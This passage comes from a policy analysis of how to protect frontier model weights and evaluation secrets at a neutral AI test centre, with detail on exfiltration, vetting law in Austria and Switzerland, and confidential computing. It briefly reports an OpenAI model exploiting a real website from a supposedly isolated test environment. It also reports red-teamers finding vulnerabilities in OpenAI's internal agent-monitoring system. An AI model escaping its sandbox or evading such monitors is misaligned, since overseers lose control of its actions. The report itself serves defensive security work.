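- *Private test questions.* Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the company had trained the model on both public sets of a puzzle test, ARC-AGI-1. Its reported scores therefore came from a semi-private set that it had not used in training.
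- *Unpublished findings.* When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2026, it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).
- *Login details.* An evaluator's passwords and access keys may open a model that no customer can use, with its safeguards off.

All five are at risk even without the weights, and they accumulate at an evaluator that works with several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought. METR also wrote a private report for each company, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. A spy who broke into METR might learn about four competitors at once, and a UN centre that tested models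 from several countries would be at least as attractive a target.

In early May 2026, hackers began a sustained campaign against the AI evaluator METR, systematically probing the systems it exposes to the internet. METR thinks they wanted money and may have been looking for access to frontier models (METR, 2026). After an earlier incident, METR had tightened its rules on putting login details on outside devices and added alerts for unusual spending on its access keys.

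The market for such access is large. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and recorded more than 127,000 outside requests, many of them from people scanning for models or trying stolen keys. One visitor sent the decoy a complete set of instructions for planning and carrying out cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). A stolen key lets a thief misuse a model, but the developer can study what the thief did and cancel the key, whereas nobody can cancel a stolen copy of the weights.

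The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) has tried to rate such risks. In workshops with AI companies, evaluators and security specialists, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, compared types of access with types of harm:

| Access | Theft of the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | High | Low |
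| Reading the internals | High | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | High |

Even prompting has a medium rating for theft because of *distillation*, in which someone collects many of a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. The ratings are expert judgements, not measured frequencies, and Google supported the project. But they fit the list above, since test results contain no weights and still get the highest rating for accidental exposure.

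Some of what evaluators learn exists only in their heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers techniques and design know-how, which people can reveal in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen in view. An evaluator who has worked with several companies may remember how one of them trained its model, and an intelligence officer could ask about it over dinner in Geneva.

Deleting records would reduce the risk, and Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require deletion. But evaluators also need records to find their own mistakes. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an SC Media column on failed cyber evaluations, asks whether an evaluator could still tell, three months later, which runs a faulty configuration had affected. A centre could keep the configuration and delete the dangerous answers, but then it could not recheck a disputed score.

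### Copying a model takes time

Model weights are such a large file that a thief needs either a fast connection or a long time to send them out over a network. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), takes up 2.1 terabytes, or 16.8 trillion bits. Sending that file takes about 4.7 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, or about 194 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second.

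A thief can shrink the file first by rounding each weight to 4 bits, usually at some cost in quality:

| Outgoing speed | 16-bit copy (2.1 terabytes) | 4-bit copy (0.525 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.7 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 47 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 194 days | 49 days |

Someone could copy the weights overnight at the highest speed, but at the lowest speed the theft would take weeks or months of steady data transfer, giving defenders more time to notice it. Defenders therefore limit the traffic that can leave the machines where the weights are stored.

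The cap does little harm to ordinary testing because text takes up little data. A page of 3,000 characters is about 3,000 bytes, so 1 megabit a second can carry about 40 pages every second. Few evaluations need to send more than that out of the building.

The cap protects the weights better if the centre holds them for a limited time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, as Charnock and colleagues note, although outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. If a centre deleted the model after four weeks, a thief limited to 1 megabit a second could take about 300 gigabytes. The stolen copy would be incomplete, with 14 percent of the full file or 58 percent of the compressed one.

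White-box tests are harder to fit under a cap. Suppose the model has 100 layers and computes 10,000 numbers in each layer for every *token*, a word or piece of a word. If the evaluators save all of them at 16 bits, each token adds 2 megabytes, and a test with a million tokens produces 2 terabytes, nearly as much data as the model itself. The evaluators would have to analyse this data inside the building and take out only their conclusions.

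A cap also works only if the network is set up the way people believe it is. According to SC Media, a supposedly isolated test environment run by the security company Irregular could reach the public internet in 2026, and an OpenAI model exploited a real website from it. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote RAND's best-known report on protecting weights, so expertise alone doesn't prevent such mistakes.

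A cap on network transfers also doesn't stop anyone from walking out with a drive. In 2012, a computer specialist at the Swiss intelligence service took home about 500 gigabytes of its data, roughly the size of the compressed model. A centre would have to control drives and ports as strictly as its network, and search people who leave.

Model weights have leaked from outside holders before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, as Hurel and colleagues recount. Because Meta had sent out the files themselves, it could not stop recipients from copying them. A frontier model at a test centre would need far better protection than LLaMA had.

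### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for that protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the American research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It defines each *security level* (SL) by the kind of attacker that the defences should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy opportunities |
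| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading states' services |
| SL5 | Those services' top-priority operations |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* also lists 38 distinct methods of attack and estimates how feasible each is for each class of attacker. The methods include running malicious code, stealing login details, tampering with hardware before delivery, breaking into the building, and bribing or threatening employees.

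The cases in Vienna, Geneva and The Hague help show which security level a neutral centre needs. Guarding against a systems administrator who sells files on her own initiative takes SL3. The Russian team that parked outside the OPCW with an antenna in the car was a state operation, and guarding against that takes at least SL4. If Moscow or Beijing made the centre one of its few top priorities, the centre would need SL5. Vienna and Geneva have many resident intelligence officers who could recruit staff and support a break-in, so a centre there with frontier weights should assume SL4 attackers from its first day.

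In July 2026 RAND extended the scale to know-how, with 44 ways to attack and five separate levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns SL5, the highest level of the original scale, into detailed requirements for data centres. Its first version has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because those take years to plan. It aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the RAND report, proposes a national American programme to reach SL5.

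Those dates are good evidence that SL5 was still a goal in 2026 and that no existing AI data centre had reached it. No leading company appears to have publicly claimed to meet it. Companies tend to describe their security in terms of their own policies, which makes them hard to place on RAND's scale. For example, the "ASL-3" security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 did not have to stop state programmes that specifically target the company. That implies a level below SL4, at least at the time.

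Weights may also be guarded less well in practice than policy requires. In *Security*, a talk on data centres published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expects companies to confine them to data centres.

This complicates the demand that a neutral centre reach SL5. If a developer's own systems can resist criminals but not a determined state, a spy may find it easier to steal the model from the developer. A centre at SL4 would then not be the weakest point, though its copy would still give the spy a second target. A reasonable minimum is that the centre, facing the attackers in its own city, protects the weights at least as well as the developer does. For now, no one outside the companies can check how well developers protect their weights, so a host government would need to see a developer's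 security assessment before it could promise to match that protection.

### Do stolen weights lose their value?

Guarding weights this closely might seem excessive if a stolen model soon becomes obsolete. Open models, whose developers publish the weights, have come close to the best closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot admits its open model Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but says it did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. These are Moonshot's claims about its own product, but if they are roughly right, an intelligence service could wait a few months and download something similar for free.

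The objection is also a reason to slow thieves down. If open models were six months behind, an equivalent model would become free at about the time a 194-day theft ended. The thief would get the whole file, but the cap on outgoing traffic would have delayed the theft until the file had lost most of its value.

The prospect of open models catching up within months is a weaker argument for relaxing security during a test. Evaluators want models before release, when the weights are most valuable and no open equivalent exists. A few months may also be enough for an intelligence service that uses the model to find flaws in other countries' computer systems, since the service can keep its access to a system after other models have caught up with the one it used to break in.

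Open models can be close to closed ones on average and still lag in one dangerous field. Some developers of open biology models leave hazardous data out of training. AISI reported in October 2026 that this filtering was effective in protein models, although fine-tuning might undo it. A closed model without safeguards could therefore have knowledge that the best open models lack, and a spy interested in weapons would care more about that than general scores.

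The objection is also somewhat circular. If rivals catch up partly by copying the leading models' answers, as OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing, then weak protection is part of why they catch up so fast. Their speed can't then be a reason to do without protection, because better security might lengthen the lead.

A model's weights therefore need the strongest protection in the months around its release. A centre can reduce the risk of theft in this period by deleting its copy, including backups, as soon as the test ends. Other secrets stay valuable for different lengths of time. A way past a model's safeguards loses most of its value when the developer blocks it, but a set of private test questions stays valuable for as long as evaluators use it, which could be years after the first model they tested with it is obsolete.

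## Which protections can only the host state supply, and can Austria and Switzerland supply them?

The operator of an AI test centre can buy guards, strong doors and isolated computers, but only a state can search police files, refuse a visa or put a spy on trial. A centre that expects attackers of the kind RAND assigns to SL4 would need its host state to use those powers well. Austria can offer more protection than it could in 2018, but in June 2026 its Court of Audit described gaps in how the state checks people and especially companies. Switzerland has a fuller procedure for checking companies. Neither country's information security law would cover the staff of an international organisation, who would work most closely with the models.

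### What money can buy

Most of the protection inside the building is for sale. An operator can cap outgoing traffic, lock up the drives, log every access and require two people to open the server room. It can hire former intelligence officers to teach engineers how a foreign service might approach them. Outside the building, the operator lacks legal powers and secret information:

| Task | What the operator can do | What only a state can add |
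|---|---|---|
| Checking staff | Interview applicants, confirm degrees, call former employers | Search police and intelligence files |
| Checking suppliers | Inspect equipment, read company registers | Ask partner services who is behind a firm |
| Getting warnings | Buy reports from security companies | Receive secrets from foreign services |
| Watching hostile officers | Film the entrance, ask staff to report approaches | Follow officers through the city, intercept messages |
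| Keeping people out | Turn someone away at the door | Refuse a visa or accreditation |
| Responding to theft | Dismiss the thief and sue | Search homes, arrest, imprison |

The state's tasks depend on each other, so a state that receives few warnings from foreign services will also vet poorly and let the wrong people into the country, however good its laws are. Suppose a centre wants to hire a network engineer whose former employer in Dubai praises him on the phone. The operator has no way of learning that a foreign service has connected the employer with the GRU. The host state's service will probably know only if that foreign service has told it, and some of Austria's partners withheld information after the 2018 raid.

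### Twice the staff, and still too few

The best public evidence on Austria is Rechnungshof Österreich's audit of how the interior, defence and foreign ministries try to prevent espionage. Members of parliament requested it in May 2024, two months after police arrested Egisto Ott.

In January 2025 the interior ministry had 207 percent of the counterespionage staff it had in January 2017. Most of the growth came after the DSN replaced the BVT. In January 2022 staffing was only 111 percent of the 2017 level, and the new service had filled 57 percent of its counterespionage posts. Three years later it had filled 88 percent. The same figures imply that the BVT had filled about 93 percent of a much smaller number of posts in 2017, so a larger share of posts was vacant in 2025 than before the raid.

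The auditors published percentages without headcounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff grew from 20 to 40 or from 100 to 200. The DSN also called the figures approximations, because the reform had changed its structure. Sixteen percent of its staff work on counterespionage, and the rest work mainly on threats such as terrorism and extremism.

A review that began in summer 2023 concluded that the DSN could not do all its new work without many more posts. The counterespionage posts still missing at the start of 2025 were mainly for staff who gather and analyse information or investigate suspects. An AI centre would depend on such staff to notice an intelligence officer taking an interest in its engineers.

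The interior ministry agreed with the auditors in its March 2026 reply. It expects the threat to grow and plans to expand the DSN despite a tight budget, but it did not say how many posts it would add or when.

Austria's defence ministry has its own counterintelligence service, the Abwehramt. Its counterespionage staff rose to 211 percent of the 2017 level in 2022 and stayed there. The service fills these posts from its own ranks, so none were vacant, though the transfers may have left gaps in its other units. The service's overtime costs still rose to about three and a half times their 2017 level by 2024. The Abwehramt also vets companies that handle classified information, and the number of these companies has grown markedly since 2022. An AI laboratory that needed its approval would add to that workload.

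### What an Austrian security check covers

Austria's civilian authorities use two kinds of check on people, and an engineer at a private AI laboratory would get the weaker one, the ordinary *security check*. It starts with a form, on which applicants for access to top-secret information must describe, among other things, their finances, health, any criminal proceedings and any relations with intelligence services.

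The DSN verifies what she writes on the form, but it may not look beyond that information or search her public social media accounts. If she leaves out a business partner in Moscow, the check may miss him. The DSN reports any signs that she might commit a "dangerous attack", a term from Austrian police law that can include spying, and the office that requested the check decides what to do.

The DSN's own staff undergo a deeper *trustworthiness check*. It covers debts, stays abroad and public online activity, and the DSN also questions referees and interviews the candidate. Between January 2022 and mid-January 2025, 38 employees or applicants did not get a positive result. At the end of that period, none of them worked at the DSN, though two worked elsewhere in the ministry. The old BVT had never withdrawn a clearance after a routine recheck, so the new test seems considerably stricter.

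Parliament introduced the deeper check because the ordinary one had proved inadequate for protecting classified information. Rechnungshof Österreich pointed out that Parliament then left the ordinary check unchanged for everyone else. The auditors asked the interior ministry to review both checks. The ministry replied that the government planned to reform the ordinary check but still had to work out the details.

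Some people who know a great deal about the DSN never had to take the deeper check. They include interior ministry officials who handle the service's personnel matters. A spy in that office could learn the names of counterespionage officers, which would be valuable even without access to case files. The legal protection commissioner, who oversees the service's operations, and his deputies were also exempt until the end of September 2025, but a change in the law now requires them to take the check. For the other officials, the ministry promised only to consider requiring it when it evaluates the law on the DSN, and warned that it would need more staff to vet them.

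According to the audit, the DSN logs its employees' access to its systems, and designated units check the logs under an instruction from June 2024, three months after Ott's arrest. This is an improvement, but it only partly resolves the question from the Ott case of whether anyone now reviews officers' database searches, because the finding covers the DSN's own systems and Ott also searched police databases. In another improvement, staff may process documents classified as confidential or higher only on computers without an outside connection, which addresses the most serious fault that the Club de Berne's auditors found in 2019.

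### The contract for the DSN's own network

Company vetting is the weakest area in the audit, and the main example concerns the DSN itself. The new service needed computer networks that met its foreign partners' conditions. In October 2021, shortly before the DSN began work, the interior ministry hired an outside company to help create them.

The ministry decided that the contract affected Austria's essential security interests and used an EU treaty provision that exempts such contracts from procurement law. It chose a firm that already knew the Austrian administration well, including the ministry. The contract cost €1.25 million.

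The firm had a *facility clearance*, a state's certificate that a company or site may handle classified information. The Abwehramt had issued it in February 2021, after a check unrelated to the ministry's contract. Such a check covers the firm's integrity, its security systems, the reliability of its people and whether others could influence it.

The legal basis for the certificate concerns the safe handling of classified information, not the prevention of espionage. According to a press release from the Rechnungshof (2026), the check relied on what the people being checked disclosed about themselves. The law gave officials no basis for using intelligence in the check, or for letting the civilian and military services share what they knew about a company.

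In June 2022 a German media company reported that the contractor had links to a former managing director of a German payments company and, through him, possibly to Russia. The auditors don't name the payments company or the man, but the description fits Jan Marsalek of Wirecard. The DSN then abandoned the plan to have outside companies build the network and did not use the contractor's design. According to the auditors, the reported links could not have served as evidence in court. The contractor may therefore have done nothing wrong, but a security service can choose another supplier without proof of a crime.

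Rechnungshof Österreich approved of the decision to drop the design but criticised the cost. It also criticised the interior ministry and the DSN for not examining whether the reports affected the firm's other projects for the Austrian state, and for not informing other ministries. Any ministry employing the firm would have wanted to know why the DSN no longer trusted its work.

The DSN told the auditors that it had no means of vetting companies, but that it uses foreign intelligence findings and open sources when it shortlists manufacturers and products for its own purchases. A foreign partner's warning may therefore steer the DSN away from a particular brand of router, even though the DSN has no legal procedure for investigating a firm and excluding it based on what it finds. A private laboratory or a UN centre could not count on this informal help.

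The auditors recommended a law that would let the state use intelligence to vet companies before it awards sensitive contracts. The defence ministry replied that such checks would need a legal basis and should come early, because bidders may see sensitive details before anyone wins the contract. The auditors agreed and clarified their recommendation. The interior ministry said it already exchanged security information with individual ministries and that a standard procedure was worth considering. It also pointed to a planned change in the Information Security Act.

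### Visas, expulsions and prosecutions

Austria's foreign ministry consults the intelligence services before it accepts any ambassador to Austria or any military attaché. For other staff, it consults them only "in some cases" before issuing a visa, according to Rechnungshof Österreich. Intelligence officers can pose as second secretaries or technicians as easily as attachés, so some could get visas without the services being consulted. The ministry replied that it refuses entry or accreditation in several dozen cases a year on the services' advice, and that such refusals prevent more espionage than expulsions do.

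When the DSN or the Abwehramt has evidence that could justify an expulsion, the agency's head tells the foreign ministry in person and generally hands over nothing in writing. This protects sources but makes it harder to establish later why a known officer stayed. The DSN told the auditors that ministries sometimes had conflicting interests in such cases. At the time of the audit, Austria ranked near the bottom of the EU for the number of diplomats expelled since February 2022. If the diplomat is accredited to an international organisation, Austria must also consult that organisation under its headquarters agreement.

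The audit shows that present law may protect international organisations better than its wording suggests. The DSN and the Abwehramt complained that prosecutors had dropped cases because they read the words "to the detriment of the Republic of Austria" in section 256 too narrowly. In December 2024 the justice ministry responded with a decree, arguing that spying on an organisation based in Austria could harm the country's reputation as a safe location. Organisations might then leave or decide not to come, and Austria would lose jobs and income.

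The decree makes it easier for a prosecutor to bring a case over a theft from a UN body, but it does not bind the courts. The espionage bill would give such cases a firmer legal basis.

### What the auditors did not examine

In line with parliament's request, the auditors left out the ministries' operational work. They did not examine whether the DSN finds foreign officers, how quickly it reacts to a warning, or what its partners send it. They audited the reorganisation of the BVT into the DSN only where it affected internal controls.

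The members of parliament had asked whether those controls were sufficient. Rechnungshof Österreich answered by listing them and reported that officials had followed the rules in the cases it sampled. But it said that its findings applied only to the time of the audit and that it could not judge effectiveness beyond that.

The critical findings deserve more weight than the reassuring ones. Auditors can read the law to confirm that a service lacks a legal power, but they cannot tell from written instructions whether officers will obey them.

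### What the new Information Security Act would change

Austria currently protects classified information received under international agreements through its Information Security Act, which provides penalties for misuse. Its own state secrets fall under an unpublished 2008 cabinet decision, which could not create criminal penalties because it is only an internal instruction. According to the Austrian parliament's summary of the reform, the secrecy rules did not apply directly to companies and research institutions.

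The chancellery sent out a draft amendment for comment in late May 2026. By 26 November the reform had reached parliament's constitutional committee but was not yet law. The details below come from the May text, Parlament Österreich's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Bundesgesetz über die Umsetzung völkerrechtlicher Verpflichtungen*, and lawmakers may have changed them since.

The draft puts both kinds of secret under one law, which also covers outsiders who receive classified information. It requires a facility clearance for any company, institution or site that needs such information to win a contract or take part in industrial work or research. According to the interior ministry, firms have so far needed a clearance only for secrets from abroad.

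Suppose an Austrian ministry hires a private laboratory in Vienna to test an American model for biological risks, and the developer agrees to supply the weights. The procedure could work like this:

1. An authorised federal official classifies the weights as secret. The draft allows this if disclosure would create a danger of considerable harm to certain interests. These include national security and another party's overriding legitimate interests, which could cover the developer's.
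2. The laboratory applies for a clearance, and the DSN carries out the ordinary security check on everyone who will handle the weights.
3. The responsible minister finds that the laboratory meets the security conditions and proposes a clearance, which a commission at the chancellery issues.
4. The minister has the site inspected regularly. If the laboratory wrongly refuses to let the inspectors in, it loses its clearance.

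An employee who then disclosed or exploited the weights and endangered one of the protected interests could go to prison for up to three years.

This would be a clear improvement for such a laboratory, which today falls largely outside the secrecy rules. But the draft would still leave gaps, although the official summary describes the protection as having none. The engineers would still get the check that parliament considered too weak for the DSN. Nothing in the draft's new wording lets officials use intelligence when they vet a company, so a firm like the DSN's contractor could probably obtain a clearance again. The government's separate plans to reform security checks on people and companies would matter more here.

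The draft also lets officials share confidential and secret information in urgent cases with someone who has not yet been checked. They must approve this in writing, have no doubts about the person and start the check immediately. The exception makes sense for a terrorist threat, but a ministry in a hurry might be tempted to use it for outside evaluators, who sometimes get a week or less with a new model.

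The Court of Audit supports a single set of rules but has a constitutional objection to the draft. The present Act exempts the whole Court from its restrictions, while the draft would exempt only the Court's president. In its comment of 25 June, the Court warned that a ministry could then refuse to show documents to the auditors and so influence what they report (Rechnungshof, 2026). Lawmakers could fix this by restoring the exemption, and they have good reason to, because without auditors the public would know far less about the DSN's vetting and its failed contract.

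### How Switzerland vets firms

Switzerland's Information Security Act, in force since January 2024, introduced a security procedure for companies that do sensitive work for federal authorities, civilian or military. Before that, Switzerland had such a procedure only for military contracts.

The federal office that wants to award a contract starts the procedure by applying to a specialist unit in the defence ministry. The unit assesses whether the bidders are suitable, including who controls them. The winning firm must carry out a security plan before it receives a certificate, which the unit can withdraw. Employees with access to sensitive material undergo personal checks.

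The Swiss procedure looks better than the Austrian one in two ways. It covers work on highly protected computer systems as well as access to classified documents, so it could apply to a contractor who maintains a test centre's servers but never reads a secret file. The unit also seems able to ask the FIS what it knows about a firm. Austria's auditors want Austria to have a similar power.

How much this helps depends on what the FIS knows and is willing to share. A vetting office that asked about Crypto AG in 2005 might have received a misleading answer, because Swiss intelligence was keeping quiet about the firm's real owners. The alleged leak of FIS secrets through Kaspersky also suggests that the service can misjudge a company it works with. As written, the Swiss procedure is stronger than the Austrian one, but there is less public evidence about how it performs.

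### Who would check the staff of a UN centre?

The two information security laws mainly protect the state's own secrets and the people to whom the state entrusts them. Their reach would therefore depend on who runs the evaluation:

| Who handles the model | Austria's draft | Switzerland's Act |
|---|---|---|
| A federal authority's own team | Covered if the material is classified | Covered |
| A private laboratory working for a federal authority | Covered if the material is classified | Covered if the work is sensitive |
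| A private laboratory working only for a developer | Generally not covered | Generally not covered |
| The staff of an international organisation | Not covered in their work for the organisation | Not covered in their work for the organisation |

Under the Austrian draft Act, only state bodies can classify information. A UN centre in Vienna could mark its test questions "secret", but the marking would have no effect under the Act. Outsiders may receive Austrian secrets only for work that an authority has commissioned, but the centre's engineers would work for the UN. Austrian inspectors would also need the centre's consent to enter, because the premises of such organisations are normally inviolable.

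This is a large gap in a city like Vienna. According to Rechnungshof Österreich, of the 8,199 people accredited in Austria, excluding relatives, about 5,700 belong to international organisations.

There are good reasons why Austria does not decide whom a UN centre employs. If it did, it could keep out a Chinese specialist at Washington's request, and China would stop regarding the centre as neutral. A centre could ask applicants to agree to an Austrian check, but the DSN, Austria's domestic intelligence service, would know little about someone who had spent her career in China or the United States. Allies often solve this by having each state vet its own citizens. That works badly among rivals, because the Americans would learn from a Chinese clearance only that China trusts the engineer.

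The host state can still help screen individuals. On request, Austria's foreign ministry gives the DSN data on employees of international organisations, which the DSN can compare with its own files. In Switzerland, the FIS already screens some international officials before they take up their posts. Both methods work best against people whom an intelligence service already suspects. An engineer with a clean record would probably pass, and the centre would have to rely on its own supervision to notice if she later began to copy files.

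## Can an evaluation be arranged so that the host's weakness matters less?

The main way to make the host's weakness matter less is to keep the model's weights out of the host city. A mistake by the DSN does much less damage if a spy in Vienna can reach only test questions and reports, not the model. But a centre that never holds the weights has to trust someone else, usually the developer or a chipmaker, and rival states may refuse to do that.

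Five arrangements seem possible. They differ in where the weights are and who has to protect them:

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Who protects them from spies |
|---|---|---|
| Copy at the neutral site | At the developer and in Vienna or Geneva | The developer's state and the host state |
| Evaluators sent to the developer | At the developer | The developer's state |
| Confidential computing | At the developer and, briefly, in a sealed computer | The developer's state, the chipmaker and whoever guards that computer |
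| Neutral office, laboratories elsewhere | At the developer and perhaps a national laboratory | The states where these are |
| Jointly guarded site | At the developer and the joint site | The developer's state and the rivals' own guards, with the host's police outside |

### A copy at the neutral site

In the simplest arrangement, the developer brings the model to the centre on an encrypted drive, and the centre's engineers load it onto computers with no outside connection, test it and delete it. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on keeping test questions secret, describes the general form, in which a trusted third party receives both the model and the questions and runs the evaluation on its own machines with both unencrypted.

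If the evaluators had their own copy of the model, they could run almost any test except those of the company's monitoring systems. But a thief could take everything, including the weights, the questions and the results, so the host's counterintelligence matters most under this arrangement.

The developer and its government would be the most likely to refuse. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluators struggle to obtain frontier weights. Its authors know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of the weights so that it could keep its questions secret. About half of them work for Google, whose cloud hosts the alternative they propose, but those employees are also well placed to know what Google has handed over.

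Protecting dangerous tests is hard even for an experienced institute backed by a single government. On 1 October 2026 AISI announced changes to the security of its frontier evaluations and said that work remained. A new centre with staff from rival states would start from a worse position.

### Sixty people or ten

Part of the risk depends on how many people can reach the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person with access has a 0.5 percent chance of being recruited by a foreign service in a given year, and that one recruitment does not make another more likely. For *n* people, the chance that nobody is recruited that year is 0.995ⁿ, so the chance of at least one recruit is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

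| People with access | At least one recruit in a year | At least two recruits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 26% | 3.7% |

Cutting the list from 60 people to ten reduces the yearly risk by about four-fifths. The last column applies if the centre requires two people to open the server room together, because a single recruit then could not copy the model alone. With 60 people, that rule would reduce the risk from 26 percent to under 4 percent.

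The last column is too optimistic because it assumes independence. A recruit can persuade a friend or choose to work the same shift as another recruit. In the Ott case, prosecutors suspect both an officer and his direct superior. A centre could guard against this by pairing people from different countries and departments, who have less reason to trust each other.

The developer's own staff also pose a risk, so a government should ask how much an evaluation adds to it. If 200 employees can already reach the weights, the chance of at least one recruit among them is 63 percent on the same assumptions. Six visiting evaluators would raise it to 64 percent, while a neutral site with 60 people would raise it to 73 percent. The gap would be wider if people were easier to recruit in Vienna than in San Francisco, which is likely for a centre with many foreign staff.

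### Evaluators who go to the developer

If outside evaluators work inside an AI company, its model can stay in California, where a thief in Vienna can't copy it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to letting evaluators do this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the pledge in an essay on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would give outsiders similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

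Anthropic has begun to do so. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the conditions:

- The team's access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff.
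- Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture, meaning its internal design, are off limits.
- Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides.

Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six evaluators are doing. This separation is a sensible protection against spies, since a foreign service that recruits someone at METR outside the six would learn little about Anthropic.

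OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, but outsiders had done similar work at the company. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents, and METR reported on 22 October that they had found new vulnerabilities. They could not have found these with only a copy of the weights in Vienna.

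A neutral centre could send its own evaluators in the same way. A spy in the host city could then steal their reports and notes, and question them when they returned, but could not steal the model.

The arrangement works badly for tests that depend on secret questions. An evaluator who types a question into a company laptop must assume the company can read it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people often overlook evaluators' need for privacy, and that without it their independence and results are hard to trust. Visitors may also end up checking the developer's tests instead of running their own. When OpenAI tested whether criminals could retrain its open model gpt-oss for dangerous tasks, it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results because repeating the work would have taken too many resources. A friendly government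 might accept such a review, but a rival probably would not.

The developer also decides whom to admit. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September to let the British AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that month asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". METR takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

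Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. An examiner has legal backing if the bank refuses to show her a file, whereas METR has only an agreement with Anthropic. An international centre would need a treaty or national laws to give its evaluators backing closer to an examiner's.

The main obstacle between rivals is the visitors' nationality. Washington is unlikely to let Chinese officials work at Anthropic with an employee's access, and Beijing has little reason to believe a report by six people from a Californian non-profit. Arms control gives some reason for hope. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up agreements during the Cold War (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025), but the START I nuclear arms treaty later led to hundreds of on-site inspections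 in its first few years (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

In nuclear arms control, the inspected state escorts inspectors at all times. Escorted evaluators could run an agreed list of tests, but they could not browse internal files and question employees freely as the METR team can.

### Testing inside a sealed computer

*Confidential computing* keeps data encrypted while a computer works on it, so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it. Two parties can use this to run a test without showing each other their secrets:

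1. One of them rents a machine with suitable chips and starts an *enclave*, a sealed area inside it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a secret key that comes from the chip's manufacture.
3. Both parties check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on. If somebody has changed the software, the fingerprint will differ.
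4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Each approves the program that will use them.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first trial of this method with a secret model and secret questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that evaluators could not see the weights of a Gemini Flash-Lite model and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI, an American research institute for AI auditing, ran the first test, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran another with questions on harmful content in a Singaporean context. AVERI's questions, which no model had ever processed, covered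 subjects such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The trial goes well beyond the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2, but Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Google did not rewrite all its proprietary software for the trial, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect everything that ran in the enclave. Outsiders could not rebuild every part of the system to check its fingerprint. Google's own services also verified the signed report, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the method ideally requires.

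Model size is another limit. The trial used a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The 2.1-terabyte model from the earlier example would need at least 27 of these processors just to hold its weights, and the enclave would have to extend across all of them. Trask and colleagues describe such clusters as the next step.

Confidential computing also has a poor security record. An attacker with skill, time and physical possession of the machine may be able to defeat it, so the sealed computer still needs a guarded room.

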